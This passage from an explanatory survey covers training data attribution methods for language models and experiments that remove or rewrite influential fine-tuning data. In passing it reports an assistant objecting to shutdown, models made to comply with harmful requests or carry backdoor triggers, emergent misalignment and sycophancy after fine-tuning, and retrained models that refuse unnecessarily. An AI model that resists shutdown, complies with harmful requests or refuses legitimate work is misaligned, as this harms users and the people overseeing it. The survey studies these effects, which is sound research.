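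Fixing the random choices also means that MAGIC's predictions are about one specific model, with the same initial parameters and the same order of examples. Ilyas and Engstrom call this the single-model setting. The 1% removal tests described earlier used this setting. In those tests, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, against about 0.25 for earlier methods, and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, where the earlier methods did no better than chance. The Gemma test involved fine-tuning only small adapter matrices on about 300,000 instruction examples. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size.

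As with any derivative, the accuracy falls for larger changes. Chen and colleagues later tested exact metagradients on CIFAR-10 and found an LDS of 0.91 when they removed 1% of the images and 0.78 when they removed 5%.

An influence score can be correct for one model and not hold for another trained on the same data. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on 236 short Wikipedia texts, half of them passages on animal welfare written by a group of advocates, and ran MAGIC with five different orders of the same texts. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential texts were all from the advocates in every run. But which texts made the top ten varied, and none of those the paper lists appeared in more than four of the five runs. Each run's check gave a correlation of 1.00, although it used only five subsets, which a random ranking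 would order perfectly one time in 120. Drawing conclusions about the data in general requires averaging over several runs.

### Sharing replays among queries

Each query requires its own replay, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one query on CIFAR-10, MAGIC takes about 15 minutes on a single A100 GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times longer. But TRAK and EK-FAC need little extra computation for more queries, while each new query to MAGIC requires another full replay. Explaining 500 outputs with MAGIC would take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

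In September 2026, Chen and colleagues introduced MAGE and SPELL, two methods that score many queries with fewer replays. They rely on the fact that replaying the sum of two query gradients gives the sum of the two queries' scores. Suppose three training examples have scores of 1, 0 and 2 for one query and 2, 0 and 4 for another. Replaying the sum gives 3, 0 and 6. The first query's scores are a third of these and the second's are two thirds, so one replay is enough if we know the two fractions. An additional forward pass through the derivatives of the training run gives the fractions for every query at once.

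Real queries aren't exact multiples of each other, so the methods estimate each query's scores as the best combination of all the replays so far. They differ in which mixtures of queries they replay. MAGE chooses mixtures that capture as much of the query gradients' total size as possible, to minimise the squared error over the whole table of scores. Queries with large gradients dominate that error, and on CIFAR-10 a quarter of the queries accounted for 99% of the table's total squared size. SPELL rescales the queries so that each counts about equally, as each does in the LDS.

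The table shows the average LDS for 500 queries after removing 1% of the data. The language model is a GPT-2-style network with 92 million parameters, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

| Method | Replays | CIFAR-10 | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixtures | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Random mixtures | 100 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
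| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL did best at both budgets, but with a tenth of the replays it reached less than 40% of MAGIC's score. MAGE recovered the scores themselves more accurately. With 100 replays, its error relative to the size of the whole table was 16% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on TinyStories, compared with 78% and 73% for SPELL. For a few particular outputs, running MAGIC on each is probably still better, since sharing replays loses much of MAGIC's accuracy.

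### Different ground truths

The correlations in these studies are hard to compare, because each team removed different data and retrained in a different way.

| Method tested | Data removed | Retraining | Largest language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD-influence | One example, throughout training | Same path | None |
| SOURCE | Mainly a random half of the examples | Average of several new runs | GPT-2, 120 million parameters |
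| AdamW-influence | One example, from one step | Same path | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
| MAGIC | Random subsets, from 1% | Same path | Gemma, 2 billion, adapters only |
| MAGE and SPELL | Random 1% or 5% | Same path | GPT-2-style, 92 million |

AdamW-influence's 0.73 for GPT-2 measures how well it ranks single examples by their effect, while MAGIC's 0.97 for Gemma measures how well it ranks random subsets, in a training run adjusted to be smooth, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't show how much better one method is than the other. Retraining along the same path is also an easier test than retraining from scratch, because it removes the random variation between runs. A developer who deleted a document and trained again would usually get a new order of examples, and the result could differ from even a perfect single-model prediction.

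None of these studies shows comparable accuracy for pretraining a large language model. The Gemma test covered only fine-tuning, and the TinyStories test covered 256 fine-tuning steps from a fixed checkpoint. For pretraining, even a single query would take several times the computation of the original run, and the errors of a linear approximation would have more steps over which to accumulate. A method that starts from a checkpoint also can't trace what the model learned before it. If a model learned a wrong date in pretraining, for example, differentiating through its fine-tuning can't identify the document the date came from.

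## What influence scores find in language-model training data

Researchers trace a large language model's output to its pretraining text by computing influence scores from the finished model, usually with EK-FAC or TrackStar. Most studies have judged the scores by reading the highest-ranked documents. In late 2026, two teams also tested the scores by removing text and training new models.

### Influential text in models of up to 52 billion parameters

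Grosse and colleagues did the first large study of this kind in 2023, using four pretrained models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their queries included simple facts, maths problems, code and role-play by a conversational assistant. For most experiments they scored at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens from the pretraining data. The assistant was a larger, fine-tuned model, so the scores show which texts made its answers more likely in the smaller pretrained models, rather than why the assistant gave them.

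A small share of the passages accounted for much of the influence. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, so each doubling of the score threshold divided the number of passages above it by about the same factor. Very influential passages are therefore rare, and a partial search of the data probably misses some of them.

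No single training passage had a dominant influence on an answer. On Grosse and colleagues' scale, a score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage to the training data would multiply the answer's probability by e, or about 2.7. Few passages scored above 0.1, and none scored above 1 for the eight queries they plotted for the largest model. The losses on the answers were much larger than 1, so each answer seems to depend on many passages.

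The researchers also checked that the method could detect copying. For six famous passages, including the opening of the Gettysburg Address, the top-ranked texts contained the passage. They found no clear case of copying in the assistant's ordinary answers, though a model could still memorise text in subtler ways.

The influential passages had more abstract connections to the query in larger models. The table compares the smallest and largest models on three queries.

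| Query | Influential text, 810 million parameters | Influential text, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant objects to being shut down | Unrelated texts that share words such as "continue" and "existing" | A science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer is reluctant to part from its crew |
| A word problem about selling clips | A legal document about clips on an elevator | An explanation of averages that counts people's friends |
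| A binary search program with its variables renamed A, B, C and D | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A binary search program in another programming language |

These are selected examples, and the passages shown for the larger model on the maths and code queries ranked second and third. The difference between models was smaller for simple facts, where even the smallest model's influential passages often contained the answer.

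To test whether influence carries over between languages, Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for each of two English queries, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with model size.

The scores can also be split by layer. In the largest model, influence was spread about evenly over the layers on average, but it was more concentrated in the upper layers for facts and famous quotations, and in the middle layers for maths, code and translation. When Grosse and colleagues counted only the middle layers, the most influential passages tended to be related to the query by theme rather than by shared words. Methods that use only the last layer, as many earlier ones did, could therefore miss this kind of influence.

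A less expected result was that influence depended on word order. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the answer "George Washington", the influential passages contained a phrase like the prompt followed by the name. Grosse and colleagues then wrote artificial passages with different word orders, and influence fell to nearly zero when the name came first. This is probably because a sentence beginning with "George Washington" mainly trains the model to predict what follows the name rather than the name itself.

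### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models solve maths problems by recalling answers from their training data or by applying a general method. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and used EK-FAC to score the same 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) for both.

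Ruis and colleagues asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model's reasoning questions included two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger model's included linear equations. Both models also calculated the slope of a line through two points. The researchers chose tasks on which the model was right at least 80% of the time. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each influence score by the loss on the answer.

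Documents that helped with one reasoning question tended to help with others of the same type. Across the 5 million documents, the scores for such questions were positively correlated, strongly so in three of the four combinations of model and task. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation. The reasoning questions also looked alike, and that alone could have produced the correlation. Ruis and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with similar-looking questions that required no reasoning. These mostly showed no correlation, although some of the original effect seemed to come from the formatting of the steps.

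They then searched for the answers in the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question, using keywords, a larger language model and manual checks. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% for the larger of the two models studied. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. The sample also contained answers to individual steps for at least 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in lower-ranked documents.

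Many of the top documents for reasoning questions showed how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, documents with the formula or a program for it appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. Code was over-represented among the documents with the most positive influence on reasoning in general, but also among those with the most negative influence, so the scores don't show that more code would always help.

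Each model answered half of its factual questions wrongly, and there is no obvious reason why a document with the right answer would support a wrong one, so the 55% and 30% are not success rates for finding the source of a fact. The larger model's questions were also more obscure, such as what year Yale's Beinecke Library opened.

The sample might also contain no document that states the fact. Suppose a model trains on a trillion tokens, and 100 documents of equal length state a fact. A random sample of 2.5 billion tokens has a 0.25% chance of including each document, so it has only about a 22% chance of including at least one.

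Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models' reasoning might instead depend on rare documents that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely, because the top documents were clearly relevant and many answers were in the sample but had little influence. This argument is fairly convincing for arithmetic with small numbers, which is common in web text, but weaker for harder reasoning, which they didn't test.

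Ruis and colleagues also retrained a model, but only on a smaller scale. When they removed the most influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data, the model's accuracy fell more than when they removed random documents or ones chosen by gradient similarity. They didn't retrain after removing pretraining documents, so the evidence that procedural documents matter in pretraining comes only from the scores.

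### Influential documents that don't state the fact

Fact tracing means finding the training text from which a model learned a fact. The word-search formula BM25 is a simple baseline. In 2022, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on facts it didn't already know. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, BM25 did better in that study than TracIn or a search based on the model's internal representations. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues found that BM25 also beat TrackStar at retrieving text that states a fact.

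This comparison favours BM25 because a document stating that Warsaw is the capital of Poland almost always contains the words "Warsaw" and "Poland", and BM25 ranks documents by rare shared words like these. BM25 doesn't use the model, so its ranking would be the same even if the model had never been trained on the documents. A gradient method is meant to find text that changed the model, which may be different text.

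A document can affect an answer in several ways without stating the fact. Frequent mentions of Warsaw may make "Warsaw" a more likely answer to any question about a capital. A sentence about the capital of Germany may teach the model how such sentences continue. A document may also get a high score by affecting only the less important words of the answer, because the query's loss is a sum over all the tokens. Suppose the answer is "It opened in 1963". If one document lowers the loss on "1963" by 0.02 and another lowers the loss on "It opened in" by 0.03, the second ranks higher even though it contains nothing about the date.

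Conversely, documents that state a common fact can, like duplicated examples, each have a low score even if the model depends on them as a group.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, point out that when a document has a high influence score but doesn't state the predicted fact, it is hard to tell whether the document is a real cause or the method made a mistake. Grosse and colleagues had a similar problem with passages whose influence came almost entirely from one or two tokens. They left these passages out of their examples because many seemed irrelevant, but they didn't know whether the scores were wrong or the influence was real.

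Some evidence supports indirect influence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Rahul Nadkarni and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact. This only partly prevented a model from learning the fact. The result shows that other text can matter, but not that influence functions identify the right text. Testing that requires knowing what the model learned from.

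### Removing a property from the training data

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues created such cases as follows:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and separate the training sentences that have it from those that don't.
2. Train one model on all the sentences and another only on those without the property, starting from the same initial parameters.
3. Keep the test questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
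4. Rank the training sentences by their influence on the full model's answers to those questions. The precision is the share of the top ten that have the property.

They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical, and each test question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one. The pairs included "There are few cars" versus "There are all cars"; "The boy hurt himself" versus "The boy hurt herself"; "Which girls ran?" versus "Which ran girls?"; and "I'm not playing anymore" versus "I'm playing anymore". A model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. To focus on the difference between the two sentences, they ranked training text by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one.

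To test facts, they used multiple-choice questions and counted a fact as learned only if the model chose the right answer under three different wordings. They included only facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten training sentences. To create the filtered data, they removed all sentences containing both entities, as well as sentences containing only one, unless that entity had at least 30,000 mentions.

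The table gives the results for the largest models. The grammar tests and the first set of facts used a general collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, while the second set used Wikipedia.

| Text removed | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Questions kept | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few…" | 98% | 91% | 69 | 86% |
| "Anymore", "ever" and similar words | 86% | 54% | 33 | 51% |
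| "Which girls…" | 59% | 45% | 191 | 50% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 75% | 50% | 354 | 30% |
| Facts, general text | 19% | 15% | 52 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 21% | 17% | 261 | 26% |

K-FAC had the highest precision for all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar had the highest for facts. Gradient similarity was usually the weakest method, but it beat TrackStar on the "which girls" questions, 37% to 15%.

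BM25 found the removed text for reflexives with 100% precision. This task was easy for BM25 because Sindlinger and colleagues had defined that text by searching for reflexive words. The two test sentences differ only in such a word, so BM25 only had to find more sentences containing it. BM25 did about as well as the best influence method on the "which girls" questions, but worse on the other properties.

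For facts, BM25's lower precision came partly from how the test compared right and wrong answers. If the two sentences are "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", subtracting one score from the other cancels the contribution of "Paris" and leaves a search for "France". BM25 did much better when it ranked documents using only the correct sentence. This setting is also more realistic, since someone explaining an ordinary answer may not have a matching wrong one. The influence methods worked about equally well with or without the comparison for facts, "there" constructions and "which girls" questions, but needed it for the other two properties.

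Many of the sentences without the property were still related to it. For example, the model might learn something about "The boy hurt himself" from "The boy hurt his knee", where "his" also has to match "boy". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Others stated the same relation for a different entity, such as the capital of another country.

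Some of the rankings were also an artefact of the scoring method. Sindlinger and colleagues normalised the gradients, as TrackStar does, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence. About 22% of the top sentences for facts had no main verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23."

The low precision for facts could also reflect a problem with the test. Removing the supporting sentences made the model fail on 52 facts in the general text, but the filtered model also got 30 facts right that the full model had got wrong. For Wikipedia, the numbers were 261 and 158. If chance changes were equally common in both directions, more than half of the facts kept for the test would not have depended on the removed text. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest instead that removing a name such as Warsaw also removes a plausible wrong answer to other questions, but under either explanation the test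 isolates grammar better than facts.

The test also made facts easier to find. To save computation, the search covered a sample of 5 million sentences. Sentences with a given grammatical property were as common in this sample as in the full corpus, but for facts, all of the supporting sentences were added to a fixed sample of other text. In the full general corpus, the supporting sentences would have competed with about 29 times as much other text, so precision there could be lower than 35%.

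### Retraining without the influential sentences

Dai and colleagues tested the indirect evidence in October 2026. If influential sentences without a property help a model learn that property, removing them should lower the model's accuracy. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena and trained five models with 67 million parameters, each initialized differently, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences.

For each phenomenon, they used half or fewer of the test pairs to compute influence with EK-FAC and kept the rest for the final test. They excluded sentences that directly showed the phenomenon, then took the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the training data. They removed these sentences and retrained each model with the same initial parameters and order of examples. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies, or the 60,000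 with the highest BM25 scores.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones in all 75 combinations of phenomenon and model. The average extra loss for a phenomenon ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points when the removed sentences were influential for a different phenomenon.

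For five phenomena, there were enough direct examples to remove 60,000 of those instead. The table shows the average accuracy after each removal.

| Phenomenon | Nothing removed | Random | BM25 | Direct examples | Influential indirect sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular and plural subjects | 93% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| Agreement across another noun | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
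| Passive verbs | 87% | 87% | 87% | 84% | 81% |
| Phrases such as "more than" and "at least" | 75% | 73% | 74% | 71% | 40% |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 74% | 77% | 78% | 69% | 64% |

Removing direct examples did less damage than removing influential indirect ones. This doesn't mean that direct examples matter less, because Dai and colleagues removed a random 13% to 87% of all direct examples, depending on the phenomenon. Direct examples were more common among the most influential sentences than in the corpus as a whole, but they were a minority of those sentences for every phenomenon.

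The indirect sentences often shared part of the phenomenon's structure. One influential sentence for reflexives was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". Its reflexive has to match the subject, as in the test sentences, but it lacks their relative clause. Such structural features were a median of 4.7 times as common in the influential sentences as in random ones. The influential sentences shared only slightly more words with the test pairs than random sentences did, so word overlap doesn't explain most of their effect.

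This is the strongest evidence so far that influence scores can identify text that affects what a language model learns, even when that text doesn't look like a direct example. However, some of the largest effects may not involve learning grammar. On sentences such as "It's herself who Karen criticized", accuracy fell from 55% to 6% after the removal. A model that no longer knew the construction would score about 50%, so the removal had given it a strong preference for the wrong sentence. The ranking selects text that favours the right answers, so removing that text leaves whatever favours the wrong ones. Dai and colleagues note that for phenomena the models had barely learned, the effect may be specific to the templates used to make the test sentences.

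The experiment also tested 60,000 sentences at a time, so it doesn't show that any one of them mattered or that a score predicts the size of an effect. The filters may have missed some direct examples too. For instance, "those products" counted as indirect evidence for agreement between "those" and a plural noun because the filter's word list didn't include "products".

### Larger models and repeated training runs

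Retraining is the main obstacle to running these tests on larger models. Dai and colleagues trained 275 models, which took about 5,700 hours on H100 GPUs. Computing the influence scores took only 190 hours on less powerful GPUs. The largest model in Sindlinger and colleagues' study had 356 million parameters, less than half the size of the smallest model Grosse and colleagues studied in 2023.

It is unclear how far the results from small models apply to large ones. Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues, which found that training data tends to affect small and large models in similar ways. But Grosse and colleagues found that influential passages were more abstract for larger models. A large model might therefore rely even more on indirect evidence, which would make its influential documents harder to recognise by reading them.

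Which documents rank highest may also depend on the training run. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model once, and the full and filtered models saw their examples in different orders, so some differences between them could be random. Dai and colleagues used five sets of initial parameters but only one order of examples. In the earlier fine-tuning experiment on animal welfare texts, the order of examples affected which texts ranked highest but not which group had written them. For pretraining, the kind of text that influences an answer may also be more stable than the ranking of individual documents, but nobody has tested this by pretraining a large model several times.

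## Changing a language model by editing its influential examples

If influence scores identify the training examples that produced a model's behaviour, editing those examples should change the behaviour. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples should weaken it, and retraining with extra weight on them should strengthen it. Either edit should have a larger effect than the same edit to random examples. Researchers mostly run this test in supervised fine-tuning, where a pretrained model learns from pairs of prompts and responses, because the data sets are small enough to make repeated retraining practical.

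### Setting up the test

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Collect queries that show the behaviour, such as questions with no known answer, paired with replies that admit this. Their average loss is the quantity to explain.
2. Score every fine-tuning example and select equal numbers from the top and bottom of the ranking.
3. Edit the selected examples by deleting them, changing their weight or rewriting their responses.
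4. Retrain from the same starting model and measure the behaviour on new prompts.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random examples.

The random edits are needed for comparison because removing a lot of data can change a model, whichever examples are removed. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* described a model that gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Deleting a random half of the data lowered this to 13.9%, so a method that selected which half to delete and also reached 13.9% would have done no better than random deletion.

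Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, add further controls. They keep the training examples in the same order in every run. They also edit both ends of the ranking to check the direction of the effect. Deleting supposedly helpful examples should weaken the behaviour, and deleting supposedly harmful ones should strengthen it. Finally, they measure other abilities, because a model that refused every question would score perfectly on admitting ignorance.

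### Planted examples and hidden-state similarity

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. They fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, training only small adapter matrices. The training data included examples they expected to be influential. In one test, 20 examples contained responses that complied with harmful requests, and the rest were harmless. Fine-tuning on such a mix raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 complied with from 0.24% to 90%.

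For each harmful answer, Li and colleagues checked whether the highest-ranked training example was one of the 20. The table shows how often this was the case for Llama 2.

| Harmful share of the data | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | Hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 25% | 29% | 41% | 53% | 98% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7% | 98% |

When 8% of the data was harmful, the three gradient methods did no better than picking an example at random. The last column shows RepSim, a simple alternative that compares the network's internal state for the query with its state for each training example, without using gradients. RepSim also did best at matching sentences with the same emotion or grammatical task, and at finding examples with the same backdoor trigger, a phrase that switches on harmful behaviour.

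RepSim's near-perfect scores cover only the highest-ranked example. In the 8% condition, its top 20 contained 51% of the harmful examples for Llama 2 but only 16% for Mistral, compared with about 11% for the gradient methods.

These tests also assume that the influential examples are the ones in the same category as the query. RepSim could do well simply because a model's internal states separate the categories, whether or not a given example changed the model. Li and colleagues provide better evidence by fine-tuning new models on only the examples each method selected. RepSim's selections produced more accurate models on the emotion and grammar tasks, while on arithmetic every method's selections worked about as well as the full data. This test measures how well a small selection teaches a task, which can differ from the effect of removing those examples from the full data.

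Damping is one of three explanations Li and colleagues offer for the poor results. They argue that the Hessian of a fine-tuned model has high curvature in only a few directions, so after damping of strength λ its inverse is close to 1/λ times the identity matrix. The influence formula then reduces to gradient similarity, which fits the close agreement between LiSSA and gradient similarity in most of their tests. But the few high-curvature directions may be the important ones. With λ = 0.1, the damped inverse multiplies a direction with curvature 0.9 by 1, while the identity approximation multiplies it by 10. Training gradients tend to lie along such directions, because the Gauss-Newton matrix consists of averaged products of gradients.

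Uncertain convergence is another possible cause. The gradient methods' accuracy fluctuated across fine-tuning checkpoints, while RepSim's stayed high.

Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental explanation to be that a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but its compliance with harmful requests changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 91 with the harmful data. This is a weak objection to the influence formula, because the formula can give very different scores to two equally long shifts in different directions.

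The study didn't include EK-FAC, and DataInf had also done worse than gradient similarity in the tests by Kachler and colleagues. The negative results therefore apply most clearly to the faster approximations.

### Replacing a sample answer with a direction

The choice of query can also make influence scores misleading. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Influence* that a trait such as sycophancy can appear in many different answers, while the loss on any one answer depends on all of its words. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge and mentioned identity checks and privacy. For that answer, the standard formula gave the highest scores to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

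Concept Influence replaces the query's loss with a measure of the trait inside the model. At a chosen layer, the model's state for an input x is a list of numbers, a(x), called activations. A direction v is another list of the same length, such as the weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates answers with the trait from answers without it. The product vᵀa(x) measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence uses the gradient of this product instead of the loss gradient and keeps the rest of the formula except the sign, which flips because an example that promotes the trait raises the product, whereas a helpful example lowers the loss. In the revenge example, the top groups now concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

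Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad examples from a narrow topic makes it behave badly on other topics too. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four data sets. Half of each set was harmless, and the other half contained biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong maths solutions. A language model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers for evil and sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100.

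Removing the examples with the most Concept Influence lowered these ratings after retraining, and removing those with the least raised them. For both traits, the method separated good from bad examples better than standard influence functions. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on all of them. For insecure code, the evil rating rose about tenfold from a starting value near 1.

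Simplifying the formula gives much faster methods. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix and dropping the gradients with respect to the parameters leaves roughly a comparison between v and the training example's activations. Projection difference first subtracts the activations for the model's own answer to the same prompt, so that an example counts only if it differs from what the model already does. The vector filter skips this subtraction. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter, not counting the time to fit the Hessian.

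The faster methods worked well when the bad examples resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the incorrect maths solutions. However, it outperformed the other methods on a real collection of assistant conversations. Training Qwen2-7B on the full collection raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training it on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil rating of 0.8.

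In the financial advice experiment, Rosser and Lee also found that methods based on activations did better than influence functions. They used each method to choose 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to remove, then retrained the model.

| Selection method | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
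| Linear probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad examples than the method based on changes in activations, but the resulting model gave twice as many misaligned answers. Apparently, some bad examples contributed more to the misalignment than others, and EK-FAC missed many of the worst. Checking the selections only against the labels, as in most of the tests by Li and colleagues, would have wrongly ranked EK-FAC above the other method.

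### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Editing influential examples can fail because the scores identified the wrong examples or because the edit was ineffective. Luo and colleagues separated these possibilities by making different edits to the same examples. They fine-tuned four models with one to seven billion parameters on 64,000 examples and studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the examples by their influence on this behaviour, then selected 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the data, from each end of the ranking.

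One supposedly helpful example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, followed by a refusal. A supposedly harmful example was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar, followed by a comparison of them.

Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Using other weights or selecting 800 or 3,200 examples didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the responses had much larger effects. Luo and colleagues kept each prompt and replaced its response with either a refusal, chosen from 80 variants, or a phrase agreeing to help. Training on the refusals made the models abstain more, and training on the phrases agreeing to help made them abstain less. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions each model abstained on after training on the refusals.

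| Model | No edit | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The gains came with some unnecessary refusals. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to about 70%. But the largest gains were on the two kinds of question that Luo and colleagues had used to compute the scores, so the models hadn't simply learned to refuse everything.

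The influence formula predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, not its content, so the success of rewriting examples doesn't confirm it. Edits to examples' weights, which the formula does cover, failed. Luo and colleagues therefore use the scores only to decide which examples to edit.

The ranking may work partly by finding prompts related to unanswerable questions. Examples at both ends of the ranking were more related to unanswerability than the average example. For OLMo2-1B, selecting examples by the absolute size of their scores worked nearly as well as using the sign, so knowing whether an example had helped or hurt added little. But relevance can't explain the whole result. A linear probe for unanswerability selected examples that worked much less well for teaching refusals, probably because many of them already contained refusals. TRAK and gradient similarity also did worse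 than EK-FAC.

The advantage over random examples was less consistent when Luo and colleagues applied the method to harmful requests. On a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's refusals, adding agreeable phrases to the helpful examples lowered OLMo2-7B's safety score from 0.79 to 0.33. Doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.35. Adding refusals to the helpful examples raised the score to 0.88, compared with 0.80 for random examples, but it also lowered the model's score on a test for unnecessary refusals from 0.52 to 0.25.

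### How far attribution methods agree

Developers would like to replace influence functions with a method that takes less compute, or at least use such a method to narrow down the data first. This works only if the two methods rank examples similarly. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five tasks, then compared the methods on 1,000 documents for each model and task.

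Agreement between families of methods was low, with negligible rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods. Even within the gradient family, gradient similarity had a negligible average correlation with a method that used the inverse Hessian.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether the difference between one method's scores for two documents could predict which document another method ranked higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. When they came from different families, it exceeded 65% only for pairs that matched a word-overlap method with an embedding method.

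Gradient similarity scores accurately predicted which of two documents the Hessian method would rank higher, and vice versa, even though the average correlation between the methods was negligible. This suggests that their rankings agree for some queries and are reversed for others. Schoenegger and Roth drew the pairs at random from all the documents and fitted a separate prediction rule for each query. Because that rule could reverse the order, it would predict every pair correctly even if the two rankings were exactly opposite. They instead take such cases as evidence that two methods can agree on pairs of documents without agreeing on the whole ranking. If some rankings are reversed, a developer who wanted to use gradient similarity because it takes less compute would first need some Hessian scores for each query to find out which case applied.

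Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing a substitute from the same family. In some experiments, Grosse and colleagues filtered documents with BM25 before computing influence. This could discard many of the documents that influence functions would rank highest. In fine-tuning data, BM25 often matched documents because they shared a prompt template.

We can't tell from low agreement which method is right, and Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain models to find out. Their Hessian method also used DataInf's formula, so the results might differ for EK-FAC. It is best to treat a method from another family that takes little compute as a rival and test it by retraining. In the financial advice experiment, the linear probe clearly beat EK-FAC.

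### Access to weights, data and training stages

Influence functions require the model's training data and its weights, which are used to compute gradients. Developers of closed models release neither, and many developers of open-weight models don't release the data. Methods based on internal states also need both the weights and the data, but word search, separate embedding models and language-model judges need only the data.

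Using a smaller model to rank examples can partly make up for not having the target model's weights. Luo and colleagues used the ranking from OLMo2-1B to choose which examples to rewrite for the other three models, and this generally worked much better than choosing at random. The two OLMo models shared 42% of their top 1,600 examples, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Using a smaller model could also save computation, but the method still requires the training data, and checking the result requires retraining, which took the most computation in Rosser and Lee's experiments.

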